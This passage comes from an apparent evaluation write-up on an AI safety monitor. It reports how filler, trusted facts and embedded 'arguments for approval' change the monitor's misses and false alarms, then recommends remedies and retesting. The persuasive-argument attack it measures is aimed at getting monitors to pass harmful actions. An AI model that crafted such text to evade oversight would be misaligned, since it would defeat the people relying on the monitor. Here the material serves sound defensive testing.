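| Harmless filler | 70 | 14 | 36 | 12 |
| Trusted fact | 16 | 12 | 5 | 37 |
| Neutral paragraph | 41 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Argument for approval | 70 | 8 | 31 | 13 |
| Trusted fact and argument | 26 | 9 | 9 | 34 |

About eight verdicts change by chance, so the 11 changes with the neutral paragraph show no clear effect. The argument adds 29 misses even though it is no longer than that paragraph, so its content must be responsible. Filler produces just as many misses but would need a different remedy. This team might try chunking for the filler, and removing the text or running a provenance check for the argument.

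The trusted fact changes about as many verdicts as filler does (42 and 48), but most of the fact's changes are corrections. The fact also makes the monitor harder to persuade. Adding the argument causes 10 extra misses when the monitor has the fact, compared with 30 when it doesn't.

False alarms fall in both of the bad versions, as they did for most guardrails in *LongGuard*, so measuring them is no substitute for measuring misses. False alarms still matter because harm is usually rare. If 10 of every 10,000 real actions are harmful, this monitor would catch eight of them on normal input and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

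After choosing a remedy, the team should rerun every version with it in place, adjusting the monitor's threshold to keep the false-alarm rate on normal input the same. Otherwise a remedy can look good just by making the monitor stricter. If the remedy splits or condenses the input, some items should contain harm that appears only when the judge connects distant passages. Someone should also write new arguments, trying them on the remedied judge while developing them, because the prompt defences that Wang and colleagues tested looked considerably stronger against old attacks than against new ones.
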